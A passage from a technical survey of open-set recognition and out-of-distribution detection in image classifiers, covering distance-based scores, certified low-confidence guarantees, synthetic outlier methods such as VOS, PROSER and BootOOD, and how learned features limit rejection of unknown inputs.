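The sphere can also fit the training data poorly in feature space. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a trained Deep SVDD sphere with a large empty region inside it. Minimising the distance to the centre doesn't make the data fill the sphere evenly, so an unfamiliar input can fall into an empty part and be accepted.

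### Compact classes and distance-based training

With several known classes, the natural extension is one centre per class, often called a prototype. The network could classify an input by applying softmax to the negative squared distances from the prototypes. This looks like a way to enclose each class, but the part of the distance that all classes share cancels:

$$\lVert F - \mu_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert F - \mu_2 \rVert^2 = 2F \cdot (\mu_2 - \mu_1) + \lVert \mu_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_2 \rVert^2$$

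The right-hand side is linear in $F$, so softmax over squared distances is a linear classifier with the same overconfidence as before. With prototypes at −1 and 1, a feature value of 10 has squared distances of 121 and 81. The difference of 40 gives the second class a score of almost exactly 1, although the input is nine units from that class's prototype.

To reject this input, the detector has to apply a threshold to the distance itself. A compactness term can help by penalising the distance between each training example and its own prototype, which leaves less room for unknown inputs within the accepted distance. But like Deep SVDD, the term applies only to known examples, so it doesn't prevent an unknown class from landing among them.

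*Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) gives each class a "reciprocal point" that represents whatever doesn't belong to it. The class's probability increases with the distance from that point. Distance alone would again give high probabilities to inputs that are merely far away, so the loss also limits how far known examples can be from the reciprocal points. The paper calls this an indirect bound on open-space risk, because the open space contains so many potential unknowns that restricting it directly is almost impossible.

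Face recognition commonly uses the angle between feature vectors instead. In the pipeline that *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) describes as standard, the system compares a new face with one stored prototype per person and accepts the best match if the cosine of the angle exceeds a threshold. The accepted region is a small, bounded cap around each prototype on a sphere. But the cosine ignores length, so in the original feature space the region is an unbounded cone. Bendale and Boult gave this as a reason not to rely on the cosine alone in OpenMax, and combined it with ordinary distance.

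### A guarantee far from the data

Hein and colleagues showed that some classifiers do have low confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$ centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues called a similar result for neural networks an important open problem.

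Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained one by adding two density models to an ordinary network. The combined score for class $c$ is

$$\hat{p}(c \mid x) = w(x)\,S_c(x) + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\frac{1}{C}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(x)}{\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,\hat{p}_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

This has the same form as the ideal output under Outlier Exposure, but Outlier Exposure left the network's behaviour arbitrary wherever neither data source had examples. Here $\hat{p}_{\text{in}}$ and $\hat{p}_{\text{out}}$ are explicit sums of Gaussian bell curves, so they determine $w(x)$ everywhere. Meinke and Hein require every Gaussian in the background model to be wider than every Gaussian in the known model. The narrower Gaussians fade much faster far from the data, so $w(x)$ goes to zero and every class's score approaches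 $1/C$. Their theorem also gives an explicit distance beyond which no score exceeds $(1+\epsilon)/C$, for any chosen $\epsilon$.

The earlier one-dimensional example, with known data centred on 0 and background centred on 4, shows why the widths matter. When both had a standard deviation of 1, the odds in favour of "known" at −6 were 79 trillion to 1. If the background's standard deviation is 2 instead, the log-odds become

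$$\log\frac{\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(x)}{\hat{p}_{\text{out}}(x)} = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-4)^2}{8} + \log 2$$

At −6 this is −4.8, or odds of about 122 to 1 against "known". With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, no class can score above 0.107 there. The region where "known" is more likely runs from about −4.3 to 1.7, so it is now bounded on both sides, even on the left, where there is no background data.

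The limit far from the data follows from the widths of the Gaussians, so the guarantee doesn't require the background images to resemble the unknown unknowns. Meinke and Hein still used background images from 80 Million Tiny Images to fit the wider Gaussians and train the classifier.

They also proved a bound on the score throughout a ball around a given input, and tested it with random noise. Around each of 200 noise images they found the largest ball in which their model provably stays within 10% of equal scores. They then searched each ball for the image that most misled each detector. The AUROCs were as follows:

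| Known classes | Outlier Exposure, plain noise | Outlier Exposure, worst noise in the ball | Meinke and Hein, worst noise in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.352 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.976 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.991 | 0.025 | 1.000 |

Meinke and Hein's model was certain to get a perfect result because the balls are defined as regions where it is safe. The informative result is in the middle column, where a network trained with Outlier Exposure rejects plain noise almost perfectly but can be highly confident about other meaningless images nearby.

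Near unknowns fall outside the guarantee because the theorem applies only beyond a certain distance from the training data. Closer in, $w(x)$ can be near one, and the output is then just the network's ordinary softmax score. In the one-dimensional example, an unknown input at −3 would still count as known. A handwritten letter that differs from a digit by one stroke is in a similar position. Meinke and Hein's AUROCs on ordinary test images reflect this:

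| Known classes | Unwanted test images | Ordinary network | Outlier Exposure | Meinke and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 0.892 | 0.958 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.788 | 0.935 | 0.942 |

In the first three rows, the model with the guarantee does slightly worse than plain Outlier Exposure. Its improvement over the ordinary network there probably comes from the shared background images, since the guarantee doesn't cover these inputs. Meinke and Hein's claim that the method causes no loss in accuracy is about right for most of their datasets, but on CIFAR-100 the classification error rose from 23.3% to 25.9%.

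### Rejection by better ordinary classifiers

The methods above assume that unknown unknowns need something other than ordinary classifier training. *Learning and the Unknown* argues that neither rejecting uncertain inputs nor adding a background class is enough to handle them. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, questioned whether special methods are necessary. They found that networks that classify known classes more accurately also reject unknown classes better.

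They first trained a small network in three ways, with plain cross-entropy and with two versions of reciprocal points, on standard benchmarks that hold back some classes of a dataset as unknowns. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unknown ones. This figure combines several datasets, and clear, distinct images make both tasks easier, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between the datasets rather than between the classifiers.

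The ImageNet experiments avoid this by keeping the data fixed and comparing networks of different designs. Vaze and colleagues chose 1,000 unknown classes that are distant from the known ones in ImageNet's hierarchy (the easy set) and 1,000 that are close (the hard set). The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard set, so accuracy accounts statistically for about 40% of the variation in AUROC on the easy set and 77% on the hard one. Among ResNets of different sizes, the correlations were 1.00 (easy) and 0.99 (hard). A vision transformer didn't fit the trend, but its earlier training had included categories from the unknown sets.

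Vaze and colleagues also improved an ordinary classifier deliberately, with longer training, stronger image distortions and label smoothing, which makes the training targets slightly less extreme. They then replaced the softmax score with the highest logit. The table gives AUROCs for two of the six benchmarks:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 6 known classes | Tiny ImageNet, 20 known classes |
|---|---|---|
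| Softmax score, earlier training | 0.677 | 0.577 |
| Softmax score, improved training | 0.901 | 0.827 |
| Highest logit, improved training | 0.936 | 0.830 |
| Reciprocal points, as published | 0.910 | 0.782 |
| Reciprocal points, improved training | 0.939 | 0.825 |

Much of the apparent advantage of reciprocal points came from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline. With improved training for both, the average AUROCs over all six benchmarks differed by only 0.0003. This version of reciprocal points also had the additional help of training on artificial unknowns.

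It's less clear that accuracy itself causes the improvement. Label smoothing and image distortions also change how confident a network is, so they could affect rejection directly. Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy. With unlimited data, cross-entropy leads to perfect calibration, so they expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated and to have low confidence on new classes. But calibration concerns inputs from the known data, and the ReLU theorem shows that it can't extend to all other inputs.

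Hein and colleagues' experiments show that accuracy doesn't determine how well a network rejects far unknowns. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another that also learned to give every class an equal score on smoothed noise images. Both had an error of 8.87%, but on house numbers the ordinary network's AUROC was 0.850 and the other's was 0.978. On CIFAR-100 images, which are closer to the known classes, the AUROCs were 0.856 and 0.850. The additional objective made no useful difference for these near unknowns, where Vaze and colleagues found accuracy most closely tied to rejection.

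For near unknowns, a distance-based objective also has no consistent advantage. Vaze and colleagues built harder tests from bird species, car models and aircraft variants, using labelled attributes such as bill shape to choose unknown classes with many or few features in common with the known ones. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, scored by its highest logit, with reciprocal points:

| Known classes | Highest logit, easy / hard | Reciprocal points, easy / hard |
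|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.835 / 0.755 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 / 0.823 | 0.870 / 0.777 |
| ImageNet | 0.787 / 0.728 | 0.793 / 0.740 |

On birds, the two networks had almost the same accuracy (86.2% and 85.9%), but the ordinary classifier's AUROC was about 0.04 to 0.05 higher, so accuracy isn't the whole explanation here either. In their 2024 ImageNet comparison, Bisgin and colleagues also found the highest logit of an ordinary network hard to beat on unknown classes.

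A good classifier alone is still far from reliable at rejecting unknown inputs. On the hard ImageNet set, an AUROC of 0.728 means that an unknown image scores higher than a known one in more than a quarter of pairs. The unknown classes' closeness to the known ones matters much more than their number. AUROC was five to six percentage points lower on the hard set than on the easy one, but increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. Vaze and colleagues conclude only that they have too little evidence to reject the idea that a good classifier is enough, and they warn against relying only on such models in practice.

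### Distance scores in recent work

Recent results give stronger evidence for using distance as a rejection score than for using any particular objective to train it. For example, Mahalanobis++ outperforms plain Outlier Exposure on ImageNet.

Erlygin and colleagues study how to predict the mistakes of a system with a fixed distance threshold, using nine benchmarks of images, audio and text. All the methods they compare use the same accept-or-reject decisions, so the results don't rank training objectives. The results do highlight an error that any distance-based method can make. A blurred photograph of a known person can be far from that person's prototype, and the system then rejects it with great confidence. To catch such cases, they add a separate estimate of image quality, because distance alone doesn't distinguish a damaged picture of a familiar face from a clear picture of a stranger.

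## Training on invented unknowns

A developer who has no suitable background examples can invent some. These could in principle fill gaps that no collected dataset covers, so it matters where each method's examples lie relative to the known data.

An example with two features shows the differences. Suppose the feature vectors of classes A and B form round clusters centred on (−4, 0) and (4, 0) respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let the logit for B equal the first feature and the logit for A equal its negative. The second feature then has no effect on the scores, so a vector at (4, 9), far above B, gets the same scores as the centre of B. Unknown inputs may land between the clusters, just outside one of them, far from both, or inside one.

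### Images from a generator

Lee and colleagues, who introduced the equal-scores target in 2018, applied it to images from a generative adversarial network (GAN). In an ordinary GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, which trains the generator to imitate the training data. Lee and colleagues also rewarded the generator for making images to which the classifier gives equal scores. The two goals conflict because the classifier confidently labels a perfect imitation of a 3. As a compromise, the generator makes images near the edge of the known data, and the classifier learns to give them equal scores.

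In the picture, scores are equal only where the first feature is zero. The generator should therefore produce examples near (0, 0), the part of that line closest to both clusters. Neither of its goals rewards examples above B, and it can meet both with only a few kinds of image.

Lawrence Neal and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (2018), started from real images instead. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a code $\mathrm{Enc}(x)$, and a generator $G$ turns codes back into images. They searched for the code $z$ that minimises

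$$\lVert z - \mathrm{Enc}(x) \rVert^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{l_c(G(z))}\Big)$$

The first term keeps the new image close to the real one, and the second lowers the logits of all known classes. The result is a "counterfactual" image, which is similar to a real digit but which the classifier no longer recognises as any digit. Neal and colleagues then trained a new classifier with these images as an extra class. If the two features served as the code, a search from (−4, 1) would move right, towards (0, 1), and not up, because moving up changes no logit.

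More recent methods use diffusion models, which produce far more realistic images. Dream-OOD, a method in Du (2025), *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, picks unusual points in a space of image features tied to class names and uses a diffusion model to turn them into images. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion with a different rule for finding the edge of the known data. The paper reports false positive rates for Dream-OOD between 24.1% and 54.0% on four tests with 100 ImageNet classes as known data, and describes its own results as near the state of the art.

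### Mixtures of two known classes

Mixing avoids the need for a generator. PROSER, which Zhou, Ye and Zhan introduced in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021), takes the outputs of a middle layer for two training images of different classes and blends them. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are these outputs, the invented example is

$$\tilde{v} = \beta v_i + (1-\beta) v_j, \qquad y_i \neq y_j$$

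where $\beta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The remaining layers process the blend like any other input, and the network learns to assign it to a garbage class. PROSER computes several garbage logits and uses the highest. The garbage class can therefore occupy several separate regions of feature space, whereas an ordinary garbage class has to fit into one. For known examples, another term in the loss encourages a garbage logit to come second, just behind the correct class.

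A blend always lies on the straight line between two known examples. In the picture, blends fill the corridor between A and B but never reach the area above, below or beyond the clusters. If a third known class lies in the corridor, training on blends can also make the network reject examples of that class.

Bisgin and colleagues tested their own version of PROSER on the three ImageNet protocols. They rewrote the code because the original could not be adapted to other networks, and they also added a missing check that the two images come from different classes. They added PROSER to an ordinary network, which had no negatives in its training data, so both groups of unwanted images came from classes that the network had not trained on. The AUROCs were as follows:

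| Protocol | Negatives, softmax score | Negatives, PROSER | Unknowns, softmax score | Unknowns, PROSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.781 | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| 2 | 0.702 | 0.758 | 0.773 | 0.798 |
| 3 | 0.736 | 0.757 | 0.801 | 0.795 |

In protocol 1, PROSER helped with the negatives, such as foxes, but not with the unknowns, such as bagels. A blend of two dog breeds probably resembles a fox more than a bagel, so we would expect this if PROSER helps only with inputs similar to its invented examples. But Bisgin and colleagues chose the number of garbage logits using validation images from the negative classes, which also favours the negatives. In protocol 3, where both groups are about equally close to the known classes, PROSER still helped only with the negatives. On unknowns, the ordinary network's highest logit gave a higher AUROC than PROSER in all three protocols.

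PROSER did somewhat better when added to a network trained with real negatives and the Entropic Open-Set loss. At an FPR of 0.1 on unknowns, the correct classification rate rose from 0.667 to 0.687 in protocol 1 and from 0.476 to 0.502 in protocol 2, but fell from 0.568 to 0.558 in protocol 3.

### Samples from the edge of each class

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, invented examples on every side of each class. Their method, virtual outlier synthesis, works on feature vectors because these have far fewer dimensions than images. It repeats these steps throughout training:

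1. Keep a queue of recent feature vectors for each known class. Compute the mean $\mu_k$ of each class $k$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread around the mean and is the same for all classes.
2. Draw random vectors from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma)$ and keep only those whose probability density is below a small value $\epsilon$. These are the virtual outliers.
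3. Pass them through the final layer and compute their energy $E$, which is high when all logits are low.
4. Train a small network $\phi$ to separate the energies of virtual outliers from those of known examples, and add its loss to the ordinary training loss.

With $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, the loss in the last step is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[-\log \sigma(\phi(E(v)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log\big(1 - \sigma(\phi(E(x)))\big)\big]$$

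where $v$ is a virtual outlier and $x$ a known example. Unlike the earlier energy-margin loss, it needs no margins. At test time, $\phi$ supplies the score for rejection.

In the picture, the least likely of 10,000 vectors drawn from class B lies about 4.3 from B's centre. Over repeated draws, these least likely vectors therefore form a ring around each cluster, including on the sides that mixing misses. But VOS checks a vector's density only under the class it was drawn from. If the centres were 6 apart instead of 8, B's ring would pass 1.7 from A's centre, among real examples of A.

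The network may also fail to reject the whole ring even when it trains on a complete ring of examples. With the logits in the picture, the centre of B has an energy of −4.0. The ring's left edge, at (−0.3, 0), has an energy of −0.7 and is easy to reject. The top has the same energy as the centre, and the right edge, at (8.3, 0), has an energy of −8.3, so it looks more familiar than a typical example of B. Changing the weights of the final layer can't fix this. The sum inside the energy is convex in the features, so a threshold on the energy that rejects two points also rejects every point between them. Rejecting the whole ring would therefore mean rejecting the centre of B. The earlier layers would have to rearrange the features, but a virtual outlier can't train them directly because it has no corresponding image.

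Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detectors, which find and label the objects in a photograph. The known objects came from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, or Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of driving scenes. The table shows the percentage of unknown objects each method accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. The CSI method learns by comparing distorted copies of images.

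| Known objects | Unwanted objects | Energy, no outliers | CSI | GAN images | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | MS-COCO | 56.9 | 59.9 | 60.9 | 47.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 58.7 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 51.3 |
| DeepDrive | MS-COCO | 60.1 | 47.1 | 57.0 | 44.3 |
| DeepDrive | OpenImages | 55.0 | 37.1 | 50.6 | 35.5 |

VOS had the lowest rate in every row without making the detectors less accurate on known objects. Its largest gain over the best alternative was 9.4 percentage points, in the first row. On driving scenes, it beat CSI by only 2.8 and 1.5 points, and the standard deviation of VOS's results over three runs was about 2 points. GAN images, made with Lee and colleagues' method, did slightly worse than plain energy on PASCAL VOC but better on driving scenes. Du and colleagues removed known categories from the test images by hand but did not separate near from far unknowns.

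VOS models each class as a normal distribution. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023), or NPOS, drops this assumption about the shape of each class. NPOS finds the known examples whose nearest neighbours are farthest away, draws new vectors around them and keeps those farthest from the known data. If class B were crescent-shaped, VOS would draw an oval around it and treat the hollow of the crescent as typical, whereas NPOS could place outliers there.

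Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, also object to the normal distribution. They create outliers by moving away from the class centre along one of the directions in which the known feature vectors vary least, or along the average of those directions. The outliers lie between the 95th and 99th percentiles of distance for held-out known examples. They report better results than earlier methods on near unknowns.

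For a round two-dimensional cluster, this shell runs from 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations, so about 5% of real examples lie beyond its inner edge. If there are instead 512 features that vary independently and all count towards the distance, 95% of known examples lie within 23.8 standard deviations of the centre. An outlier that far out along a single direction would be easy to recognise despite its ordinary overall distance, because real examples rarely deviate by more than 4 standard deviations in any given direction. The effect is smaller for real features because they are correlated.

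### Real outliers altered to be harder

Distributionally robust training starts from real outliers and asks how bad they could become. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) replaces the outlier term of Outlier Exposure with its worst case:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}':\; W(\mathcal{D}',\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}) \le \rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}'}\big[J_E(x')\big]$$

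Here $J_E$ is the equal-scores loss and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance examples have to move to turn one distribution into another. In practice, the method shifts the outliers' feature vectors in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the network on the shifted vectors.

Suppose an outlier lies at (1, 8) in the picture and may move by up to 2. The network scores it 0.88 for class B. The worst position it can reach is (3, 8), where the score is 0.998. The outlier moves towards higher confidence, which doesn't always mean towards the known data. Here, its distance from the centre of B falls only from 8.5 to 8.1.

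The method guarantees that if the unwanted inputs a classifier meets in use follow a distribution within $\rho$ of the training outliers, their average loss can't exceed the worst case that training minimised. A developer can't check this condition for unknown unknowns, and a large $\rho$ may turn outliers into examples of known classes. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe methods of this kind as an attempt to bridge the gap between auxiliary and real outliers. Hein and colleagues' noise training used the same idea, but we can't infer from its success on noise how well it works for photographs of new classes.

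The table summarises which places in the picture each approach supplies with training examples:

| Place of the unknown input | GAN and counterfactual images | Mixtures | Edge samples | Outlier at (1, 8), altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), between the clusters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| (4, 4.3), just above B | No | No | Yes | No |
| (3, 8), well above both | No | No | No | Yes |
| (4, −9), far below B | No | No | No | No |
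| (4, 1), inside B | No | No | No | No |

A network may still correctly reject inputs from a region with no training examples, but none of these methods trains it to do so.

### BootOOD and results on near and far unknowns

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) combine mixing with the idea of short feature vectors from the Objectosphere loss in *BootOOD*. They first train an ordinary classifier well after it stops making errors on the training data. By then, the feature vectors of each class usually gather tightly around their mean, and the class means have the same length and lie equally far apart, a pattern known as neural collapse. No class then lies between two others, which removes one danger of mixing.

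It also makes blends shorter than known examples. If every class mean has length $m$, measured from the centre of all the data, a blend of two of them with weight $\lambda$ has the squared length

$$m^2\Big[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\Big(1 + \frac{1}{C-1}\Big)\Big]$$

With ten classes, an equal blend is two thirds as long as a class mean, and a 90:10 blend is 89% as long. BootOOD trains an auxiliary output to place blends at one of several shorter target lengths and penalises blends that point in the direction of a known class. However, the published algorithm rescales each blend to length one before computing the length loss, so the formulas don't fully explain how training shortens the vectors.

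Wang and colleagues compared BootOOD with many other methods. For CIFAR-10, the near unknowns were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-200, which has 200 ImageNet classes, the near unknowns were NINCO and a set of closely related ImageNet classes, and the far ones were plants, textures and varied photographs. Some of the AUROCs were:

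| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.877 | 0.910 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Energy | 0.869 | 0.917 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.907 | 0.931 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| VOS | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| NPOS | 0.873 | 0.918 | 0.793 | 0.944 |
| BootOOD | 0.924 | 0.963 | 0.842 | 0.893 |

On CIFAR-10, BootOOD did best of these methods on both near and far unknowns. Outlier Exposure with real images did better than BootOOD on near unknowns (0.941) and slightly worse on far ones (0.957). On ImageNet-200, BootOOD improved on the softmax score by less than 0.01 for near unknowns and did worse for far ones. NPOS had the best result on far unknowns but a weak one on near unknowns.

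VOS, which had improved object detectors, was no better than the plain energy score on CIFAR-10. Its training evidently went wrong on ImageNet-200, where the network classified only 49.7% of known images correctly, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary one. The ImageNet-200 result is therefore weak evidence about virtual outliers.

The choice of rejection score accounts for some of BootOOD's apparent gain. Wang and colleagues used feature length on CIFAR-10, entropy on CIFAR-100 and the softmax score on ImageNet-200. With the softmax score on CIFAR-10, BootOOD reached an AUROC of 0.892 on near unknowns, only 0.015 above the ordinary network. Feature length, which BootOOD is supposed to train, did worse than chance on the near unknowns of CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.431. Wang and colleagues say they chose each score on validation data from the known classes, which can't show how well a score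 rejects unknowns, and they don't say what they measured.

### Do invented examples become known unknowns?

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Known Meets Unknown* that generative methods depend on assumptions about unknown inputs, and that the images they generate may not represent real unknown inputs. The same applies to the other methods. Once a network has trained on blends of known classes, for example, blends are known unknowns. The network may reject new blends reliably, but that doesn't show how it will treat other kinds of unfamiliar input.

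Mixing assumes that unknown inputs lie between known classes, and VOS assumes that normal distributions describe the known classes well enough to locate their edges. A diffusion model also brings in outside data, because it was trained on a huge collection of real images. A request for something close to a dog may therefore produce a fox. That could make its outliers more useful than blends, but they are then partly background examples from an undocumented collection, which may include the classes used in the test.

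The results partly fit the objection. PROSER helped more with foxes than with bagels, and on ImageNet-200 BootOOD helped only with near unknowns. Wang and colleagues also tried inventing examples by shuffling parts of the feature vectors. They report, without giving figures, that this tended to help more with far unknowns than with near ones. The kind of invented example therefore seems to affect which unknowns a network learns to reject. On CIFAR-10, however, BootOOD's blends helped with digits and textures at least as much as with near unknowns.

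### The case for a tight shell

Defenders of edge samples can reply that a developer can build a shell of training examples around the known data without guessing what the unknown classes will be, because the shell depends only on data the developer already has. If the examples surround the known data closely on every side, the network learns where that data ends. A letter, a photograph and an object nobody has thought of all lie outside that boundary. Unlike a uniform background, the shell also places every example near the boundary.

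This works only if the shell is complete. In the picture, 27 examples spaced one unit apart are enough for a ring of radius 4.3. With 512 features, even a very coarse shell with an example within 60 degrees of every direction would need more than $10^{32}$ examples. Real feature vectors vary mostly in far fewer directions, but unknown inputs may differ from the known data in the remaining ones. In practice, the network has to fill in most of the shell from a small sample.

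The network also has to reject inputs beyond the shell, and the training examples don't guarantee that it will. A score based on distance from the known data keeps moving towards rejection as an input moves outwards. The energy may not, as the right edge of B's ring shows.

The evidence for the reply is mixed. On all four tests, VOS reduced the share of unwanted objects that detectors accepted, without using any real outliers. *VMF-GOS* (2026), which samples outliers from a low-density ring on a sphere, reports better results than methods with real outliers on versions of CIFAR in which some classes have few examples. These results show that edge samples can replace collected outliers in some settings, but not that the shell is tight on every side. A tight shell should help most with near unknowns, provided that their feature vectors lie outside the known clusters. Yet on ImageNet-200, NPOS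 did worse on near unknowns than a simple distance to the nearest neighbours, which needs no invented examples.

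## Why learned features limit every method

A distance to the nearest neighbours depends on an image only through its feature vector $F(x)$, and so do the softmax score, the highest logit and the energy. Two images with the same feature vector therefore get the same value of any such score $g$:

$$F(x) = F(x') \;\Longrightarrow\; g(F(x)) = g(F(x'))$$

If an image of a known class and an image of an unfamiliar object have the same learned features, no threshold on a score $g$ computed from those features can accept the first and reject the second. Such overlaps are likely because training a classifier favours features that separate the known classes from each other. The loss does not penalise the network for discarding a feature that matters only for a class absent from training.

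### A network that discards colour

Suppose the known classes are red circles and red squares, and a blue square turns up in use. Two numbers describe each input: the shape $s$ (−1 for a circle, 1 for a square) and the colour $c$ (0 for red, 1 for blue). The network computes one feature, which is also the logit for "square", while its negative is the logit for "circle":

$$F = w_s s + w_c c, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_c} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial F}\, c$$

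Every training example is red, so $c$ is zero and the classification loss $J$ never changes $w_c$. Most training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. If it multiplies $w_c$ by 0.999 per step, an initial value of 0.2 falls to about 0.00001 after 10,000 steps. The shape weight $w_s$ doesn't decay to zero because training on the loss keeps increasing it. With $w_s = 3$, a red square and a blue square both have a feature of 3 and a softmax score of 0.998 for "square". Any score the developer computes from $F$ has an AUROC of 0.5.

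Without weight decay, $w_c$ would keep its random initial value, and rejection of the blue square would depend on that value's sign. If $w_c$ were 0.2, the blue square would have a feature of 3.2 and look more like a square than the red ones do. If $w_c$ were −0.2, the feature would be 2.8 and the blue square would look slightly less like a square than they do.

Background examples can make a network keep the colour, but only if it needs colour to tell them from the known classes. The table assumes a larger network that could represent both properties:

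| Background examples | What sets them apart from the known classes | Blue square in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing to learn from | Accepted |
| Red triangles | Shape | Accepted |
| Blue triangles | Shape and colour | Depends on which property the network uses |
| Blue circles and squares | Colour | Rejected |

Even the last set of background data does not determine how the network will treat a green square, because the network may have learned to detect either blue or the absence of red. Both solutions have the same training loss.

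### How much information survives

Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, estimates how little information a classifier needs to keep. Naming one of $k$ classes takes only $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits, which is 4 bits for ten classes and 10 bits for a thousand. He expects a classifier to work by removing everything else. Trained networks don't have to remove that much, since a vector of a thousand features has room for much more, and information that doesn't interfere with classification can remain by accident, so the amount that remains has to be measured.

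Garrepalli's test is an "oracle", a second classifier that learns to separate known from new classes using the feature vectors of both. A developer couldn't build one for unknown unknowns, but its accuracy shows whether the feature vectors contain the necessary information. If the oracle does well and the ordinary score does badly, the score is at fault, but if both do badly, the features are the more likely cause. Garrepalli found that both the scores and the features needed improvement on standard image benchmarks.

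*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* applies the same idea to two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Its oracle is a linear classifier, tested on new images from the same sources. Even it couldn't clearly separate the known classes from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes in the larger ImageNet hierarchy. The paper calls the gap between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect 1 "irreducible error", because it argues that no method using these features could remove it.

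A linear oracle can't justify so strong a conclusion. If known feature vectors fill a disc and unwanted ones form a ring around it, no straight boundary separates them, even though their distance from the centre does. The oracle's error is therefore an estimate of the overlap, and a more flexible classifier might find less of it.

A smaller experiment in the paper shows overlap more directly. A ResNet-18 learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. The feature vectors of dog images fell almost entirely among those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. The network could tell cats from the other two classes using any features that separate animals from vehicles, and dogs share most of those features.

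### Irrelevant features

Rejection can also fail when the feature vector contains the information needed to recognize an unfamiliar input. Suppose known inputs have 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar class differs only by a shift of 4 in one of them. A detector that measures distance using only that feature has an AUROC of 0.995. If it uses all 100, random variation in the other 99 obscures most of the shift, and the AUROC falls to about 0.77. A developer who doesn't know the unfamiliar class can't tell which feature to use.

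*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* measured this effect by giving the Mahalanobis distance an unfair advantage, using the images it was supposed to reject to choose how many directions in feature space to keep. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the choice did not transfer to other kinds of images. For one vision transformer, keeping the 32 directions that worked best against ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist plants.

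The scores that Zou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GAFD-CC*, compared on a single ResNet-50 show a similar dependence. ReAct caps unusually large features before computing the energy. ViM also measures the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the known data. GAFD-CC, their own method, combines the energy with the feature vector's deviation from the mean of the predicted class. The table gives the percentage of unwanted images accepted when 95% of known ones pass:

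| Score | iNaturalist plants | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 52.8 | 66.3 | 100.0 |
| ReAct | 19.3 | 45.8 | 98.1 |
| ViM | 71.8 | 14.9 | 84.9 |
| GAFD-CC | 18.4 | 11.0 | 86.7 |

ViM is excellent on textures but worse than plain softmax on plants, even with the same network and features. GAFD-CC does well on both, so a better score can recover much of what softmax misses. The ImageNet-O column makes the task look harder than it is, because that set consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 mistakes them for known classes with high confidence.

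### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that the highest logit helps recognize unfamiliar images mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by detecting new ones.

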